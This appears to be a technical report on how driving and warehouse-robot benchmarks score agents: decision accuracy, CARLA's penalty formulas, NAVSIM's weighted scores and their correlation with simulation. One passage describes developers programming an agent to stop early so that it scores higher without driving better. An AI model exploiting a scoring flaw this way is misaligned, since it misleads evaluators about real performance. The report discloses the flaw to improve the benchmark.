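The agents did much worse on the left turns than on the parked cars. TransFuser++ stopped at every blocked corridor but never waited for a gap in traffic, so an agent that can recognise a blocked road evidently can't always judge moving cars. Several agents also did badly when they were right to go. HiP-AD went at all six usable gaps in one of the two left-turn scenes and crossed none cleanly. Even the expert went at more than half the gaps where it should have waited.

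### Caution and risk that the average leaves out

Bulat and colleagues tested four more driving scenes in which every variant is passable. The average excludes these scenes because stopping is never correct in them, so it omits some of the clearest cases of needless caution.

In one of these scenes, a vending machine and two waste bins stand at the side of an otherwise open road. TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing reached into the lane. TransFuser++, SimLingo and the expert passed cleanly every time. In another scene, the researchers placed 14 different objects half a metre into the lane, with about 8 metres of free road beside them. TFv6 passed 12 of them without trouble but refused to pass a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each. Four refusals are too few to show how TFv6 responds to chairs in general, but they suggest that it was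 reacting to the object rather than to the space available.

The corridor between a vending machine and two street barriers shows the opposite problem. Every agent tried every width, down to 2.32 metres. TFv6, TransFuser++ and BridgeDrive had 42 clean passes between them, but in 15 of these the car cleared a barrier by less than 0.13 metres. Bulat and colleagues allow that much space for a wing mirror, so a real car's mirror might have hit the barrier. The risk was unnecessary, because even in the narrowest corridor a car that keeps to the middle has 0.24 metres on each side. These 15 runs still had driving scores between 86 and 97.

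Decision accuracy does not detect close passes, since it counts any pass without contact as correct. A benchmark that uses it should also report the smallest clearance in each such pass.

An agent's boundary in one scene can be a poor guide to its boundary in another. SimLingo passed cleanly between the barriers when they were as little as 2.44 metres apart, a narrower gap than any other agent managed, but it needed 3.38 metres between the parked cars, more than any other agent.

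### A warehouse robot that forgot how to stop

The same method works for robots. Bulat and colleagues tested X-Mobility, a navigation network for a wheeled warehouse robot, in aisles where heavy slabs, pallets or stacks of cartons left only a single gap. A neighbouring aisle was always open, so the robot never had to force its way through.

X-Mobility had a decision accuracy of 0.34. It passed cleanly in 40 of 115 runs at passable gaps. It stopped at all 15 blocked gaps between carton stacks but at none of the 40 blocked gaps between slabs or pallets. The stops at the cartons probably reflect a general tendency to stop more than an ability to recognise blocked gaps, because it also waited in front of most of the passable gaps between cartons.

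The researchers then trained the whole network further on demonstrations with slabs and pallets. The new version passed every passable gap cleanly in all three scenes, even between the cartons, which were not in this training. But it no longer stopped at any blocked gap, and all 15 runs at blocked gaps between cartons ended in contact. Its decision accuracy still rose to 0.50, and a developer who looked only at that number, or at the share of clean passes, would have missed the failure to stop. Neither version ever took the open aisle.

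### What the labels assume

Whether a path counts as blocked depends on a chosen threshold. Bulat and colleagues' 2.30-metre limit for the car allows 0.13 metres for a mirror and 0.10 metres of clearance on each side.

For the left turns, the available crossing time is the typical time between oncoming cars minus the time each car occupies the crossing area. If this is long enough to cross from a standstill with a margin of 0.5 seconds, the agent should go. If it is too short even for a car that enters already rolling, with the same margin, the agent should wait. Gaps that only a rolling car could use don't count towards the score.

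Two separate checks tested how much these choices matter. One varied the margin from 0 to 1 second, and the other counted the widest blocked gap between the parked cars (2.07 metres) as passable. The expert stayed first, at 0.70 to 0.83, TFv6 second, at 0.58 to 0.64, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive last, at 0.22 to 0.33. The agents in between changed places, so their order means little.

They didn't vary the assumption about how hard the car accelerates. The crossing time of 2.02 seconds in the first left-turn scene assumes 7.04 m/s², the highest acceleration they recorded, which would take a car from 0 to 50 km/h in two seconds. At a brisk but ordinary 3 m/s², the same crossing takes about 3.1 seconds. A 2.6-second gap therefore counts as usable, although most human drivers starting from the line would be right to let it pass. Every agent took such gaps, so none lost points for waiting, but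 a more careful agent would.

The small number of scenes is a bigger limitation. Two of the three scenes behind the average are versions of the same left turn, so two thirds of the score comes from that turn. None of the scenes tests whether an agent stops for a pedestrian. Adding scenes is slow, since running all seven driving agents takes about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

### When a wrong go costs more than a wrong stop

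Decision accuracy gives equal weight to stopping at an open gap and driving into a closed one. The first costs some time, and the second may injure somebody. Suppose that failing to pass an open gap cleanly costs 1 and going at a blocked one costs $k$. In a test with equal numbers of open and blocked gaps, the average cost per gap is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m + k\,g)$$

where $m$ is the share of open gaps that the agent fails to pass cleanly and $g$ is the share of blocked gaps where it goes.

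TransFuser++ and the third trained version of PlanT 2.0 have almost the same decision accuracy, 0.49 and 0.50, but they reach it in different ways. This version of PlanT 2.0 passes every open gap cleanly and never stops, so $m$ is 0 and $g$ is 1. TransFuser++ stops at every blocked corridor and never waits for traffic, so $g$ is two thirds across the three scenes. Its decision accuracy implies that $m$ is about 0.35.

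| Cost of a wrong go | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0, third version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

With equal costs, PlanT 2.0 is slightly ahead. If a wrong go costs ten times as much, TransFuser++ is clearly ahead.

This result depends on which failures count as wrongly going. At open gaps, TransFuser++ fails both by stopping and by driving into things. If all of these failures were collisions and each also carried a penalty of 10, its average penalty would rise to 5.1, about the same as the other agent's. A benchmark that penalises some mistakes more than others should therefore count stops and collisions at open gaps separately.

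The comparison also depends on how often an agent meets each kind of gap. On real roads, most narrow gaps are probably passable. If only one in a hundred is blocked and the penalty for a wrong go is 10, TransFuser++ has an average penalty of 0.42 and PlanT 2.0 only 0.10. The penalty for a wrong go would have to be more than about 100 times that for a needless stop before TransFuser++ did better again. That ratio seems too high for a scraped bumper and far too low for hitting a pedestrian. If researchers publish the two rates separately, along with the number of collisions at open gaps, readers can apply penalties and frequencies that suit their own streets.

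## Combining progress and violations into one score

A competition needs a ranking, so most benchmarks combine progress and violations into a single number. The formula determines how much progress makes up for a collision. Developers also optimize for the score, and some have found ways to raise it without improving the driving.

### Multiplied penalties

The first two versions of the CARLA Leaderboard multiply penalties together. Each route starts with an infraction penalty of 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor:

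$$\text{driving score} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here $R$ is the percentage of the route completed, $p_j$ is the factor for one type of infraction, and $n_j$ is the number of infractions of that type. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* lists five factors: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. An agent that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70, or 42.

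CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* keeps these factors and adds three more. Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle and reaching a scenario's four-minute limit each have a factor of 0.70. The factor for slow driving can be as low as 0.70 in each quarter of the route. In both versions, distance driven off the road adds nothing to the score, because the program subtracts the off-road share of the route from the penalty term.

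### When stopping early pays

Each infraction removes a share of the score the agent has accumulated so far. An agent that commits infractions at a steady rate therefore reaches a point after which driving further lowers its score.

Suppose an agent hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route. After $d$ kilometres, its score is $10d \times 0.6^d$. The score is 6.0 after one kilometre and 7.2 after two, but falls to 3.9 after five and 0.6 at the end. The agent would therefore score about twelve times higher by stopping after two kilometres than by finishing the route.

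In general, let $I$ be the factor by which the penalty term shrinks per kilometre. The score is proportional to $d \times I^d$, which is highest at

$$d^* = \frac{1}{-\ln I}$$

For $I = 0.6$, $d^*$ is 1.96 kilometres regardless of route length. Stopping early raises the score whenever $d^*$ is shorter than the route, which is whenever finishing would bring the penalty term below $1/e$, about 0.37. Two vehicle collisions are enough to bring it below that, since 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36.

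Zimmerlin and colleagues found that on Leaderboard 2.0, where routes average about 10.3 kilometres, an agent scores higher by stopping early if $I$ is below 0.907. That value corresponds to roughly one vehicle collision every five kilometres. They estimated $I$ at 0.43 for their own agent, TransFuser++, which made 1.18 kilometres the best stopping point. Because the estimate was rough, they programmed the agent to set its target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres. CARLA eventually shuts down a blocked route but applies no separate penalty.

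On the public validation routes, stopping raised the agent's driving score from 0.96 to 5.10, although it cut the share of route distance completed from 68.5% to 11.5%. Stopping also raised the score of a version trained without the test town, from 1.08 to 3.73. Zimmerlin and colleagues acknowledge that these gains reflect no improvement in driving. They entered the agent in the 2024 CARLA Challenge, came first on one track and second on the other, and published the scoring flaw with a proposed remedy.

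Other teams probably did the same. None of the leading entries on the secret test routes completed more than 18.1% of the distance, and Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them stopped early, whether deliberately or not. Low completion alone doesn't prove this, because UniAD covered only 1.4% of the validation routes without any stopping rule. But the CARLA team later confirmed that participants had learned over time that ending the simulation partway scored higher than trying to finish.

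### The normalised driving score

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed penalising the frequency of infractions instead of their number:

$$\text{normalised driving score} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j/d}$$

where $d$ is the distance driven in kilometres. The agent with one vehicle collision per kilometre now has a penalty term of 0.6 throughout, so its score rises steadily from 12 after two kilometres to 60 at the end.

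This formula gives much higher scores than the original. To bring them back to a similar range, Zimmerlin and colleagues multiplied every factor by 0.2, giving 0.10 for a pedestrian collision and 0.12 for a vehicle collision. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that, with these factors, TransFuser++ scored 4.94 when it drove on. For the version that stopped, multiplying the published averages for completion and penalty gives only about 2.1, so the new formula reverses the incentive and favours driving on.

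However, the rescaling also changed the relative weights of infractions. With the original factors, one pedestrian collision lowers the score as much as running 3.1 stop signs, compared with 1.3 under the rescaled factors of 0.10 and 0.16. Raising every factor to the same power would have lowered the scores without changing these relative weights.

The normalised score also suits only long routes, because it counts violations per kilometre. With the original factors, one pedestrian collision on a completed 10-kilometre route gives a score of 93. On a completed 150-metre route, the same collision counts as 6.7 per kilometre and gives a score of 1. Gerstenecker and colleagues use the normalised score only for the long validation routes and keep the official driving score for shorter ones.

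### CARLA's formula since 2025

In March 2025, with Leaderboard 2.1, CARLA switched from multiplying penalties to adding them:

$$\text{driving score} = \frac{R}{1 + \sum_j c_j\, n_j}$$

The table lists CARLA's coefficients $c_j$ next to the earlier factors. The last two columns show the score of an agent that completes the route with one infraction.

| Infraction | Factor, 1.0 and 2.0 | Coefficient, 2.1 | Score after one, 1.0 and 2.0 | Score after one, 2.1 |
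|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 60 | 58.8 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 65 | 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70 | 71.4 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 (2.0 only) | 0.40 | 70 | 71.4 |
| Scenario timeout | 0.70 (2.0 only) | 0.40 | 70 | 71.4 |
| Driving too slowly, per quarter of the route | down to 0.70 (2.0 only) | up to 0.40 | 70 | 71.4 |
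| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80 | 80 |

For a single infraction, the old and new scores are nearly the same, so the designers seem to have kept their earlier judgement of how bad each infraction is. The two formulas give different scores when infractions accumulate. The next table shows scores for the agent that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route. The normalised scores use the original factors.

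| Distance driven | 1.0 and 2.0 | Normalised | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 30.0 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 60.0 | 12.5 |

Under the 2.1 formula, an agent with a steady infraction rate always raises its score by driving farther, though the second half of this route adds only 1.4 points. CARLA left the routes and scenarios unchanged but advises against comparing 2.1 scores with 2.0 scores, because 2.1 scores are higher overall.

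### What an agent can still gain by stopping

The new formula removes only part of the incentive to stop, because hazards don't come at a steady rate. Suppose an agent has covered 90% of a route without an infraction and will certainly hit a pedestrian if it continues. Ignoring speed penalties, it scores 90 if it stops for good and 50 if it finishes. If the collision is only possible, stopping gives the higher expected score when the probability of a collision is above 20%. Stopping also scores higher if the agent would have to run a stop sign to finish, since finishing would then score 80.

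An agent with $S$ penalty points and a completed share $r$ of the route gains by stopping if the rest of the route would cost more than

$$\frac{(1+S)(1-r)}{r}$$

further penalty points. For a clean agent this threshold is 1.0 halfway through the route, 0.25 at 80% and 0.11 at 90%. So a cautious developer could still program a clean agent to stop near the end. An agent with a bad record has less to lose. After nine vehicle collisions in the first 90% of the route, it scores 12.3 by stopping and 12.5 by driving on and hitting a tenth vehicle.

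A good driver stops for a pedestrian and continues once the pedestrian has crossed, but an agent that stops for the sake of its score never needs to continue. TransFuser++ stopped after a fixed distance, whether or not anything was in front of it.

The same formula can also reward an agent for continuing when it should stop, as in the closed corridor between parked cars. Before the 2025 change, hitting both cars and finishing the route scored slightly less than stopping there with 40% of the route completed. Under the new formula it scores 41.7, slightly more than stopping.

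### An example log that doesn't match

CARLA's documentation for version 2.1 contains an example log in which the agent ran one red light and then strayed too far from its route. Straying ends the route but has no coefficient, so the penalty term should be 1/1.4, or 0.714, but the log shows 0.8. The agent completed 25.4% of the route, so the driving score in the log is 20.3 instead of 18.1.

The documentation for versions 1.0 and 2.0 gives the same scores in its example, although those versions use a factor of 0.70 for a red light. A value of 0.8 would match one stop sign violation in all three versions, but the log lists none. The example is probably outdated. Anyone who relies on the score should read the penalty function in their installed code, or run a short route with one red light and check the resulting score.

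Correct average scores can also look inconsistent, because CARLA computes a driving score for each route and then averages those scores. Multiplying average completion by average penalty gives a different number. For the TransFuser++ that drove on, average completion was 68.5% and average penalty was 0.04. Their product is 2.7, but the driving score was 0.96.

### Gates and a weighted average

NAVSIM and nuPlan use gates for serious violations and a weighted average for everything else. Version 1 of NAVSIM calls the result the PDM Score, or PDMS:

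$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is the multiplier for at-fault collisions (1, 0.5 or 0). DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. EP is progress, from 0 to 1. TTC (the time-to-collision check) and C (comfort) are either 0 or 1 for each scene.

An agent with progress of 0.9 and full marks on everything else scores 11.5/12, or 0.96. If it fails the time-to-collision check, it scores 6.5/12, or 0.54. If it hits another car and is at fault, it scores 0.

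Without the gates, good driving elsewhere could make up for a crash. If NC were a term in the average with a weight of 5, an agent that hit somebody but got full marks otherwise would score 12/17, or 0.71.

The weights also set a price on standing still. A car that doesn't move has no progress but full marks on everything else, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58. That is more than the 0.54 of the car that covers most of the distance but fails the time-to-collision check once. Because progress and time to collision have equal weights, no moving car that fails this check can beat a stationary one. (NAVSIM handles progress differently in scenes where its reference planner covers less than 5 metres.)

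Version 2 of NAVSIM uses the same structure for its extended score, EPDMS. It adds driving direction and traffic lights as gates, and adds lane keeping and the consistency of successive plans to the average. According to NAVSIM's documentation, the weights are 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision and 2 for each of the other three terms, 16 in total. The human-reference filter can turn a failed measure into a pass. Running a red light brings the score to 0, but failing the time-to-collision check lowers it by 5/16 instead of 5/12, because the added terms reduce the check's share of the average even though its weight is still 5. That failure would lower the example agent's score from 0.97 to 0.66.

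nuPlan's closed-loop score, on which NAVSIM modelled PDMS, has the same structure, but comfort counts for less in it than in PDMS.

### How averaging over scenes weakens a gate

A gate can reduce the score for one scene to zero, but a benchmark averages over many scenes. Suppose one agent has no collisions and progress of 0.9 in each of 100 scenes, for an average score of 95.8. Another hits a car in four scenes, scoring zero in each, and scores 100 in the other 96, so it averages 96.0. The second agent ranks higher because its extra progress in the 96 scenes outweighs the four crashes.

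CARLA's average has a similar limit. Suppose agent X completes ten routes and hits a pedestrian on one of them, while agent Y completes all ten but runs a stop sign on six. Under the 2.1 formula, X averages 95 and Y averages 88. Raising the coefficient for pedestrians cannot reverse this order, because X would still average 90 even if the collision reduced that route's score to 0. On Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes, a single pedestrian collision can lower an agent's average by at most 0.45 points.

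Designers can limit this dilution by using the worst result instead of the average. The CARLA RAI Challenge's *RAI Leaderboard* keeps CARLA's multiplied penalties but runs each route under several versions of a disturbance, such as different kinds of weather. It then averages the lowest driving scores from each type of disturbance. An agent that scores 70, 40 and 65 in three kinds of weather and 60 and 55 with two kinds of camera noise gets (40 + 55)/2, or 47.5, compared with a plain average of 58.

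A minimum is sensitive to chance and to the number of runs. Adding a fourth kind of weather can lower the score but never raise it, so scores can be compared only between agents that took the same tests.

### Keeping safety separate

Some benchmarks avoid setting an exchange rate between progress and safety. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium keep cost, the tally of unsafe events, separate from reward. Developers then look for the agent with

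$$\text{the highest expected reward, subject to expected cost} \le L$$

where $L$ is the cost limit. OpenAI's experiments used a limit of 25 per episode.

A common training method subtracts $\lambda \times (\text{cost} - L)$ from the reward, where $L$ is the limit on cost. The program raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent is below the limit. The designer therefore chooses a tolerable level of harm, and training adjusts the weight to meet it.

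When agents are ranked this way, the winner can depend on the limit. Suppose agent A has a reward of 20 and a cost of 10, and agent B has a reward of 25 and a cost of 30. With a limit of 25, B is disqualified and A wins, but with a limit of 35, B wins. Reducing cost further below the limit doesn't improve an agent's rank, so an agent with a cost of 24 and slightly more reward beats one with a cost of 0. A limit on average cost can also hide rare disasters. An agent with 95 episodes at a cost of 0 and five at a cost of 400 has an average cost of 20, which is within either limit.

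A plain table of events needs no weights or limits. CARLA (2018) published success rates for an early driving benchmark and, separately, the average distance driven between infractions. Such a table shows that one agent is better if it does at least as well in every column, but if each agent is better in some columns, readers have to decide for themselves what matters.

Designers who still want a ranking can compare agents on the most serious events first and use progress only to break ties. But a car that never moves would then rank first or tie for first. To prevent this, a benchmark can require agents to complete, say, 90% of the route distance before it compares their collision rates. The safe success rate is stricter, but it gives running a stop sign the same weight as injuring a pedestrian.

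### What each formula trades

Exchange rates show more clearly than coefficients how a formula weighs progress against violations. The NAVSIM row in the table is based on 100 scenes in which the agent would otherwise score 0.9 for progress and full marks on everything else.

| Scoring method | What costs as much as one collision with a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| CARLA 1.0 and 2.0 | 1.4 vehicle collisions, 1.9 red lights or 3.1 stop signs |
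| CARLA 2.1 | 1.4 vehicle collisions, 2.5 red lights or 4 stop signs |
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 2.3 scenes with a failed time-to-collision check, or progress lower by 0.023 in every scene |
| Cost limit | Nothing if the agent stays below the limit |
| Event table | Left to the reader |

In CARLA 2.1, an agent that hits one pedestrian on an otherwise perfect route scores 50, while one that runs five stop signs without hurting anyone scores 44. A designer could defend this by arguing that five run stop signs show an agent that doesn't recognise stop signs, while one collision might be bad luck. But the score can't be read as a measure of harm. To use it that way, one would need to know how often each infraction leads to an injury. If one pedestrian collision in ten caused a serious injury, and one run stop sign in 5,000 did, the exchange rate would be 500 stop signs instead of four. (Both frequencies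 are invented.)

The coefficients also count some events twice. An agent that runs a red light and hits a car as a result gets 0.4 points for the light and 0.7 for the collision. This makes sense if the red-light coefficient is supposed to measure obedience to the law and the collision coefficient harm, but less sense if both are supposed to measure danger.

### Where the weights came from

CARLA's documentation justifies the penalty coefficients only by the severity of the infractions and cites no accident data or survey. It is plausible to penalise hitting a pedestrian most and running a stop sign least, but the sizes of the differences between the coefficients are a matter of judgement.

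NAVSIM's weights don't trace back to evidence about safety either. According to the *NAVSIM* paper, the 5, 5 and 2 come from the 2023 nuPlan Challenge and from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that uses them to choose between its own possible paths. They were useful for making that planner drive well in nuPlan, which is a different purpose from comparing the safety of other agents.

PDM-Closed is also the planner against which NAVSIM measures progress. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) reports that PDM-Closed scored 99.9 for progress but only 94.6 for avoiding at-fault collisions, lower than every camera-based planner in the comparison except one that doesn't use its camera input. The human drivers had a perfect collision score and 87.5 for progress. Nearly all of the 5.2 points they lost overall were therefore a penalty for making less progress than PDM-Closed,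 which had more at-fault collisions.

### Testing whether a ranking survives other weights

The NAVSIM paper calls its weights robust because the top three entries in its 2024 challenge kept their places when all three terms had equal weight. This is a weak test because progress and time to collision already had equal weights, so the change only increased the relative weight of comfort. Almost every agent has a comfort score near 100, so this could hardly have affected the ranking.

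A better test varies the ratio between progress and safety. Kirby and colleagues publish component scores for more than 20 planners, including several versions of their own, DrivoR. Multiplying the average component scores would give the wrong totals, because several failures often occur in the same scene. But the published totals for the drivers below can be reproduced to within 0.1 points by assuming that every at-fault collision also fails the time-to-collision check and that progress is already zero wherever a gate closes. The table repeats the calculation with other weights, listed in the order progress, time to collision, comfort.

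| Driver | 5, 5, 2 (official) | Equal | 2, 8, 2 | 8, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.8 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 91.7 |
| DrivoR, with the most training data | 94.6 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 93.5 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 92.8 |
| Centaur | 92.6 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 89.8 |
| iPad | 91.7 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 90.4 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 87.5 |

Equal weights leave the order unchanged, as in the challenge. Centaur overtakes DriveSuprim once time to collision has about 1.7 times the weight of progress, so it leads when time to collision counts four times as much. Centaur scores better on collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and worse only on progress.

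Kirby and colleagues describe DrivoR as close to human-level performance, but that claim depends heavily on how the score is weighted. DrivoR scores 0.2 points below humans with the official weights, 2.2 points below with weights that favour safety, and 1.8 points above with weights that favour progress.

Some orderings survive. DriveSuprim does at least as well as iPad on every component, so no choice of positive weights should put iPad ahead. A developer or reader can test a whole ranking with the following procedure:

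1. **Save the components for every episode.** These are the event counts, route completion and each partial score. Averages are not enough, because gates and multiplied penalties apply within an episode.
2. **Look for agents that are at least as good on everything.** Their lead over the others doesn't depend on the weights.
3. **Set a range for each exchange rate.** For example, one pedestrian collision might equal anything from 4 to 500 run stop signs. Ranges for exchange rates are easier to argue about than ranges for coefficients.
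4. **Draw about 1,000 sets of weights from these ranges.** For each set, also draw a new sample of routes, with replacement, and recompute every score. This accounts for uncertainty about both the weights and the test situations.
5. **Report how often each agent beats each other agent.** If A beats B in 98% of the draws, the order is solid. If it does so in 60%, the two should share a rank.
6. **Give the break-even weight for close pairs.** Readers can then decide which side of it they are on.

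This test doesn't show how the agents would have driven if their developers had aimed for different weights. Many planners learn to predict the benchmark's own measures and pick the path with the highest predicted score, so the benchmark's weights shape how they drive. DrivoR predicts each measure separately, and a user can change the weights without retraining it. Evaluators should run such planners once with the official weights and once with weights that favour safety. If the second run has far fewer collisions and only slightly less progress, the official weights were causing many extra collisions for little extra progress.

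## Checking the score against full simulation, human judgement and real roads

A ranking can stay the same under every reasonable choice of weights and still be wrong, so researchers compare the score with something they trust more. They can compare a low-compute test on recorded scenes with full simulated drives, a robot's social measures with people's opinions of it, and any simulator's results with those from real machines.

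The result is usually a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A rank correlation of 1 means both measures put the agents in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. A linear correlation shows how closely the agents' two scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other.

### One plan per recorded scene

NAVSIM's test of a single four-second plan takes little computation because the program never has to produce new camera images. A planner without random elements gets the same score every time. Most recorded driving is too easy for such a test. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that keeps its speed and direction scores 79, compared with 91 for the human driver. The designers therefore removed the scenes this car handled well. On the remaining test set of about 12,000 scenes, the car scores 21 and the human driver scores 95.

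*NAVSIM* checked its score by running 151 planners through 396 scenarios in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator, where each drive lasts 15 seconds and the planner decides ten times a second. NAVSIM's score followed the closed-loop score more closely than an older open-loop score based on distance from the human's path did, both overall and within each of the five families of planners. Shortening the closed-loop drives to four seconds improved the match, as did extending NAVSIM's plans towards eight seconds. Making the other cars in the closed-loop drives react to the planner hardly changed the match.

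Some of this agreement is expected because NAVSIM's formula reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score. If both use a bad rule for assigning fault, comparing them won't reveal it. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the 114 learned planners come from training 19 versions of two networks on six sets of data each. NAVSIM was designed for planners that use cameras, but nuPlan cannot supply camera images, so all 151 planners received exact positions and a map instead. The paper warns that a high NAVSIM score does not always mean a high closed-loop score, and it recommends testing on CARLA as well.

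### A second plan from where the car might end up

A single plan can't show whether a car recovers from its own mistakes. Version 2 of NAVSIM adds a second stage for this, which Cao and colleagues call pseudo-simulation:

1. The planner makes a four-second plan from the real camera images, and the program scores it and notes where the car ends up.
2. Before any planner is tested, the designers have already prepared images from other places the car might have reached by then. These lie up to 2 metres to either side of the human's position, at intervals of half a metre, and at 5-metre intervals along the road. A reconstruction of the scene from the recording supplies the images.
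3. The planner makes a new four-second plan from each of these places, and the program scores each plan.
4. The program averages the second-stage scores, giving most weight to the places nearest to where the first plan ended, and multiplies the average by the first score.

In symbols,

$$\text{score} = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}_i\, s_{2,i}, \qquad \hat{w}_i \propto e^{-d_i^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where $s_1$ is the first-stage score, $s_{2,i}$ is the score from place $i$, $d_i$ is the distance of that place from the end of the first plan, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1. The weights $\hat{w}_i$ add up to 1.

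Suppose the first plan scores 0.8 and ends between two prepared places, 0.1 metres from one and 0.4 metres from the other. If distances are in metres, the weights are 0.68 and 0.32. If the planner then scores 0.9 from the nearer place and 0.3 from the farther one, the second-stage average is 0.71 and the final score is 0.8 × 0.71, or 0.57. The score of a planner that drifts sideways therefore depends mainly on what it does after drifting.

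Cao and colleagues compared this score with eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan for 83 planners and found a linear correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.83 when the score used a single stage. The method needs about 13 plans per scene, while the closed-loop drive needs 80. The correlation stayed above 0.85 when only a quarter of the prepared places were used.

Another test checked whether the artificial images themselves cause failures. A camera-only version of TransFuser scored 62.3 on the real first-stage images and 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions. It scored 44.2 on artificial images from the shifted positions, so the shift lowered the score far more than the image quality did.

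But the 0.89 correlation comes from planners that received exact positions from nuPlan, as in the earlier check, rather than from camera-based planners. The planners also ranged widely in quality, from ones that just keep the car's speed constant to the best rule-based program, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The two measures may agree less on planners that are all fairly good, which are the ones developers usually want to compare.

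Comparing "version 2" scores also requires checking which test they come from. Many papers apply the version 2 formula to the version 1 test scenes and leave out the second stage, a practice that Cao and colleagues discourage. Those scores are often around 90, while the best score on the official two-stage test in March 2026 was 56.6.

### Eight planners on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues made a harder comparison, between NAVSIM and a different simulator. They searched published papers for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive and found eight with complete results. In the table, the collision and progress columns show NAVSIM's average component scores, and the driving score comes from Bench2Drive.

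| Planner | NAVSIM total | Collision term | Progress | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

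The NAVSIM total has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. Among its components, progress has the highest correlation (0.83), followed by staying in the drivable area (0.71), time to collision (0.59) and the collision term (0.45). Distance from the human's path tracks the driving score much less closely. A useful error measure would have a rank correlation close to −1, but Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven planners, and the figures they print give −0.14.

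SafeDrive is the clearest exception. It is best on all three safety components and third on the NAVSIM total, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, but SafeDrive has the third-highest progress of the eight, and these driving scores don't penalise slowness. They also suggest that the benchmarks can disagree because small errors grow over a whole route, which could explain some of the drop. Another possible cause is that SafeDrive handles CARLA's artificial images less well.

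### What eight planners can show

With eight planners, the rough 95% intervals are 0.3 to 0.97 for the progress correlation and about −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision term's. The data therefore don't establish that progress predicts closed-loop driving better than the collision term does. Removing SafeDrive alone raises the collision term's correlation from 0.45 to 0.67.

The collision scores are also too close together to rank most of these planners. Seven of the eight lie between 97.8 and 98.6. On 12,000 scenes, the difference between 98.3 and 98.5 is about 24 scenes, if every collision scores zero. In *NAVSIM*'s own tests, training TransFuser three times gave collision scores from 97.7 to 98.0, a larger difference than 0.2 points. When much of the order is due to chance, the scores would correlate weakly with any other measure, even if they measured collisions perfectly.

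A small difference in score can mean a large difference in safety. SafeDrive's 99.5 corresponds to at-fault collisions in about 0.5% of scenes, while UniAD's 97.8 corresponds to 2.2%, more than four times as many.

The closed-loop results are noisy too. Wang and colleagues estimate that the same planner's driving score varies by about 5 points between runs, and most of the published scores come from a single run. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, in third and fourth place, are only 2.3 points apart, which is less than that variation.

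The paper sets out to test the version 2 measures, but its correlations use version 1 totals because more planners have them. It lists version 2 totals for only five planners. Their rank correlation with the driving score works out at 0.4, or −0.3 with SparseDriveV2's score from before the evaluator fix. Five planners are too few to support either figure, but the change of sign shows how little is known about the relationship between version 2 totals and the driving score.

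### Why agreement with the driving score is not evidence of safety

Even a reliable correlation of 0.90 would mainly show that NAVSIM predicts the driving score. That score starts from the share of the route completed, so it partly measures progress.

Suppose planner A finishes all 100 routes but hits a car on 20 of them. Its average score is 92 under the older CARLA penalties. Planner B never hits anything, but it finishes only 80 routes and gets stuck halfway on the other 20, so it averages 90. A low-compute test that measured only progress would correctly predict that A scores higher, but a developer would learn nothing from it about the 20 crashes.

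Wang and colleagues' results show the same weakness. They found that drivable area multiplied by progress, with no collision term, predicts the driving score as well as the full formula does, so the comparison is not much use as a check on safety. They recommend a simpler formula that keeps the collision term, and they note that the components they drop might matter more for future planners.

A better check would compare NAVSIM's collision term with collisions per encounter in closed-loop simulation, and its traffic-light term with red lights run per red light reached. Researchers could do this if papers published the event counts behind their driving scores. Researchers should also test several trained versions of each planner.

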